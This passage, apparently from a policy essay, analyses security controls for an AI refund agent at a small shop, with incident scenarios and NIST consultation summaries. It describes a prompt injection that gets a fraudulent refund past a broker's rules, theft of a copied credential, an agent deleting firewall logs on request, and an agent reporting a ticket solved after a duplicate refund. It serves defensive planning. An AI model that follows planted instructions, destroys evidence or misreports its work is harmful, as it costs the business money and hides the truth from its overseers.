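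| Limits on data flow | Prevents payments and messages to the wrong party, if the account details are right | Prevents them, if the limits cover every way out | Nothing, if the runtime enforces them | Nothing, because the owner wants the money on his own card |
| Verified identity | Records which agent acted, if each has its own | Records which agent acted, but not who wrote the instruction | Prevents use of a copied token, if the receiver also demands a private key | Records whom to pursue, if the registered owner is real |
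| Broker that holds the payment key | Bounds, at whatever its rules allow | Bounds, at whatever its rules allow | Bounds, if the provider refuses every other credential | Bounds, if its rules limit each owner or the shop's total |
| Log outside the agent | Records, if it includes what the agent read | Records, if it keeps the planted text | Records, if the broker and the provider write their own entries | Records, but the pattern may show only across customers |

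Only the rate limit and the broker cap the loss in all four columns. In the compromised column, a control's effectiveness also depends heavily on where it runs. If the shop moves its date check and its list of permitted recipients from the runtime into the broker, both start to work against an intruder without any new rules.

### Four incidents at the shop

Suppose the shop runs all ten controls. Its broker sends refunds only to the original card, never refunds more than the customer paid for the order, and allows at most 10 refunds in a burst and then 20 an hour.

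In the first incident, the confirmation of a 38-dollar refund gets lost and the runtime retries. The idempotency key prevents a second payment. The next day the customer asks where her refund is, and the agent, in a new session, issues another one under a new key. The cap on the order stops this refund if she bought only one lamp, but if she bought two, another 38 dollars goes out. She probably won't complain, and the agent will report the ticket as solved. The manager will notice only by comparing refunds with damage reports and finding two payments for one broken lamp.

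A prompt-injected agent gives the manager more to see. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to refund 90 dollars to a stranger's bank account, and the broker refuses because the payment isn't going to the original card. The attacker then buys a rug, plants a claim that the warehouse has confirmed damage, and asks for a refund to his own card. Unless the broker reads the warehouse's record, this request meets every rule and he gets the 90 dollars. The manager's best warning is the earlier refusal, so the log has to include refused calls as well as completed ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST to standardise reports of near-misses, including blocked attempts and contained injections.

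Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes an attack in which planted text leads a support agent to try to add an action that forwards logs to an outside address. The attempt fails because someone has to republish the agent before its tools can change. This limit is useful, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting a refund through a tool the agent already has.

The third incident is a stolen credential. The payment key is in the broker, but the runtime still holds a token for the customer database, and a thief copies it. If the database also requires a private key that the thief doesn't have, it rejects the token at once. If it accepts the token alone, the first control to take effect is the limit on lookups. With the same limit as for refunds, the thief can read 130 customers' addresses in six hours, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

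The manager can spot the thief by looking for database lookups that match no tool call in the runtime's log, but only if the agent has its own credential. People often lend agents their own passwords and tokens, which the OpenID Foundation (2026) calls the most pressing threat to agent systems today. That ranking may reflect the foundation's work on login standards, but the practice does cause a real problem. If the manager had lent the agent her login, her lookups, the agent's and the thief's would all appear under her name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

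In the last incident, a fraudster's assistant passes every identity check and claims 90 dollars for an intact rug, attaching a generated photograph. If the shop requires the rug back before paying, that requirement is the first control to act, and the claim fails. If the shop waives returns on cheap goods, the first control to act is the limit of 100 dollars a month per verified owner, which still lets through one such claim per owner each month.

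Nothing in that single ticket will alert the manager. She could ask for the goods back on a random tenth of claims, and a fraudster would have no torn rug to return. If he makes three false claims, he has a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one such request. If he makes 22, the chance is 90 per cent.

### When nobody knows the cause

The manager usually starts with a $90 refund that nobody can explain. The Computing Research Association's *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls debugging an agent "incredibly difficult", so she may not learn the cause for weeks.

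Even official categories can require knowledge she doesn't have. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get past its operator's restrictions. It counts actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so it doesn't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for research into model behaviour, and the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. But a shop would have to investigate an incident to know its category, so choosing the category first would delay the response.

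The first response to a failure should suit every possible cause, as stopping the agent, copying its memory and replacing its credentials does. The limits on what the agent may do should also hold whatever the cause, because the operator sets them before she knows which kind of failure will come first.

### Permissions for the strongest plausible adversary

The shop should set the agent's permissions as if the strongest plausible adversary would use them, then add reliability controls for everyday errors. Which adversaries are plausible depends on the deployment. Anyone with an email address can write to this agent, so the shop has to expect a persistent fraudster with many accounts. If the shop installs add-ons from public marketplaces, it should also expect an intruder in the runtime. It needn't plan for someone who controls the payment provider, because none of its own safeguards would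 help.

This doesn't mean refusing everything an attacker could misuse. Let b be what a permission saves the shop in a year, L the most an attacker could take in one attack, and q the expected number of such attacks a year. The permission is worth granting if

b > q × L

Suppose 240 customers a year need a refund to a new bank account. If a person spends five minutes on each at 30 dollars an hour, that costs 600 dollars a year. An attacker who misused the permission for six hours could take 13,000 dollars, so the shop should give the agent this permission only if it expects less than one such attack in about 22 years. The manager knows the yearly cost fairly well but can only guess how often attacks will happen, so she should keep this job for a person.

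The agent should, however, issue refunds to the original card, within the rate limit. At 60 a day, the same manual work would cost about 55,000 dollars a year, more than the losses from four attacks of the maximum size.

Permissions alone don't prevent everyday errors. If 1 per cent of those 60 daily refunds went out twice, at an average of 40 dollars, the shop would lose about 8,800 dollars a year without reaching a limit. Idempotency keys, date checks and saved copies of old records are therefore worth having, even though most do little against an attacker.

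The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting an agent with little access and widening it gradually. Three months without incident are decent evidence that a shop's agent makes few mistakes, so the manager might review fewer of its refunds. But attackers may not have found the shop yet, so the same record is very weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attack, and it isn't a good reason to allow payments to new bank accounts.

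Other deployments need different combinations. An agent that only reports parcel locations to logged-in customers needs a strict limit to each customer's own orders, but no idempotency keys and hardly any approvals. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may encounter a malicious skill that can use everything in the agent's session, so it should run in isolation, without live credentials or access to backups, and its deletions should first go through a dry run. A rate limit gives no useful bound on very large single actions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) mentions a scenario from the software company Docusign in which an agent renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. A person should approve each action of this kind, because even one mistake is unacceptable.

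### The objection from cost

These controls burden the shop every day, even if no attack ever comes. Honest customers have to wait for returned rugs to arrive. CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, lowered the share of finished tasks by about 7 percentage points in its developers' test and by more in later tests. Someone also has to maintain the broker and the separate log. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with huge cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT was the only respondent to raise this concern directly.

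Strict controls can also backfire. If the agent can't open a record that an employee needs, she may give it her own password to finish the ticket. The shop then has weaker limits on the agent than before, and it can't tell from the log whether she or the agent took an action.

The objection is strongest against controls that slow every ticket, and it justifies leaving some of them out, but it is much weaker against a ban on actions that legitimate tickets almost never require. A small shop should begin with the controls that slow tickets least: idempotency keys, refunds only to the original card, emails only to the address on the account, and a daily cap at the payment provider, if available. It can add a broker when its possible losses justify the work.

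The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out refunds. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. The shop might find it cheaper to refund every claim under 15 dollars automatically, with a limit per customer, than to have the agent decide each one.

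### Controls that work against each other

Automatic retries help when a connection drops, but they can also give an attacker more tries. Suppose a model that screens tickets has a 2 per cent chance of letting a planted text through each time it reads it. If the runtime repeats the check after each refusal, up to three checks in all, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 6 per cent. The runtime should retry after a technical failure but treat a refusal as final. An attacker may still cause technical failures, for instance with text that makes the model produce a malformed reply, so each ticket also needs a cap on retries.

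Rollback can destroy evidence. If the shop restores last week's copy of the agent's memory, it may delete the planted note that would have shown when the takeover began. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a proposal from the software company Elastic for a security centre that isolates suspicious agents and rolls back their changes before a failure spreads. Such a system needs to act quickly, but it should copy the agent's memory and files before it restores anything. The copies contain customers' messages and addresses, so the shop has one more store of personal data to protect.

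Disposable environments carry a similar risk, because deleting them can also delete evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes it harder for an intruder to stay. They list collecting and retaining evidence as a separate practice. A team that deletes the agent's container after every ticket has to export the logs first.

An agent can sometimes destroy evidence with its ordinary permissions. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

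Stopping when in doubt protects the shop's money and records but makes the agent less available. Under the same guidance, operators should make agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain, but keep partial functions running when something fails. The shop can do both by stopping each tool separately. For example, it can suspend refunds while the agent continues to look up orders, so a customer asking about a parcel doesn't have to wait for a fraud investigation.

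Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and what doing nothing would cost. For the shop, an attacker working at the rate limit can take 2,000 dollars an hour after the initial burst. Pausing refunds for an hour would cost 100 dollars if it delayed 20 honest refunds and each delay cost 5 dollars in goodwill. The pause is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent. Closing the whole support desk would cost more, so it would require stronger evidence.

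An attacker who knows this rule can trigger false alarms to keep refunds suspended. The manager should be able to suspend one customer's refunds without suspending everyone's, and should review any alarm that recurs.

### What respondents told NIST

In January 2026 NIST asked companies, researchers and others how to secure agents. In May it published a summary of their responses as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards.

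In Wallsten and Oh Lam's digest of more than 80 filings, most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. The controls they recommended most often were least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. These established practices suit a compromised agent especially well because security engineers have long had to contain compromised programs.

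Respondents saw more need for change in identity, monitoring and incident reporting. Many considered NIST's identity guidelines a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft said existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The US legal definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, covers violations of law or security policy and events that endanger information "without lawful authority". The shop's agent has authority to issue refunds, so a mistake about a return period might be neither. October's definition of a control incident fills part of this gap by covering uninstructed actions, but only those that are significant and get past the operator's restrictions.

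*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that guidance is still lacking on how organisations should grant agents access to tools and how several agents should work together safely. It recommends combining fixed rules with defences that use a model's reasoning. The shop needs both, since its broker can check the recipient of a refund but can't judge whether an email misinforms a customer about her rights.

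Agreement among respondents is weaker evidence than a test, because many of them sell the controls they recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies want NIST to adopt their own approach to agent identity, which would give the chosen company a lasting advantage. They also expect a voluntary NIST standard to become the benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. If so, a small shop could choose some of its controls to satisfy an insurer, whether or not they suit the attackers it is likely to face.
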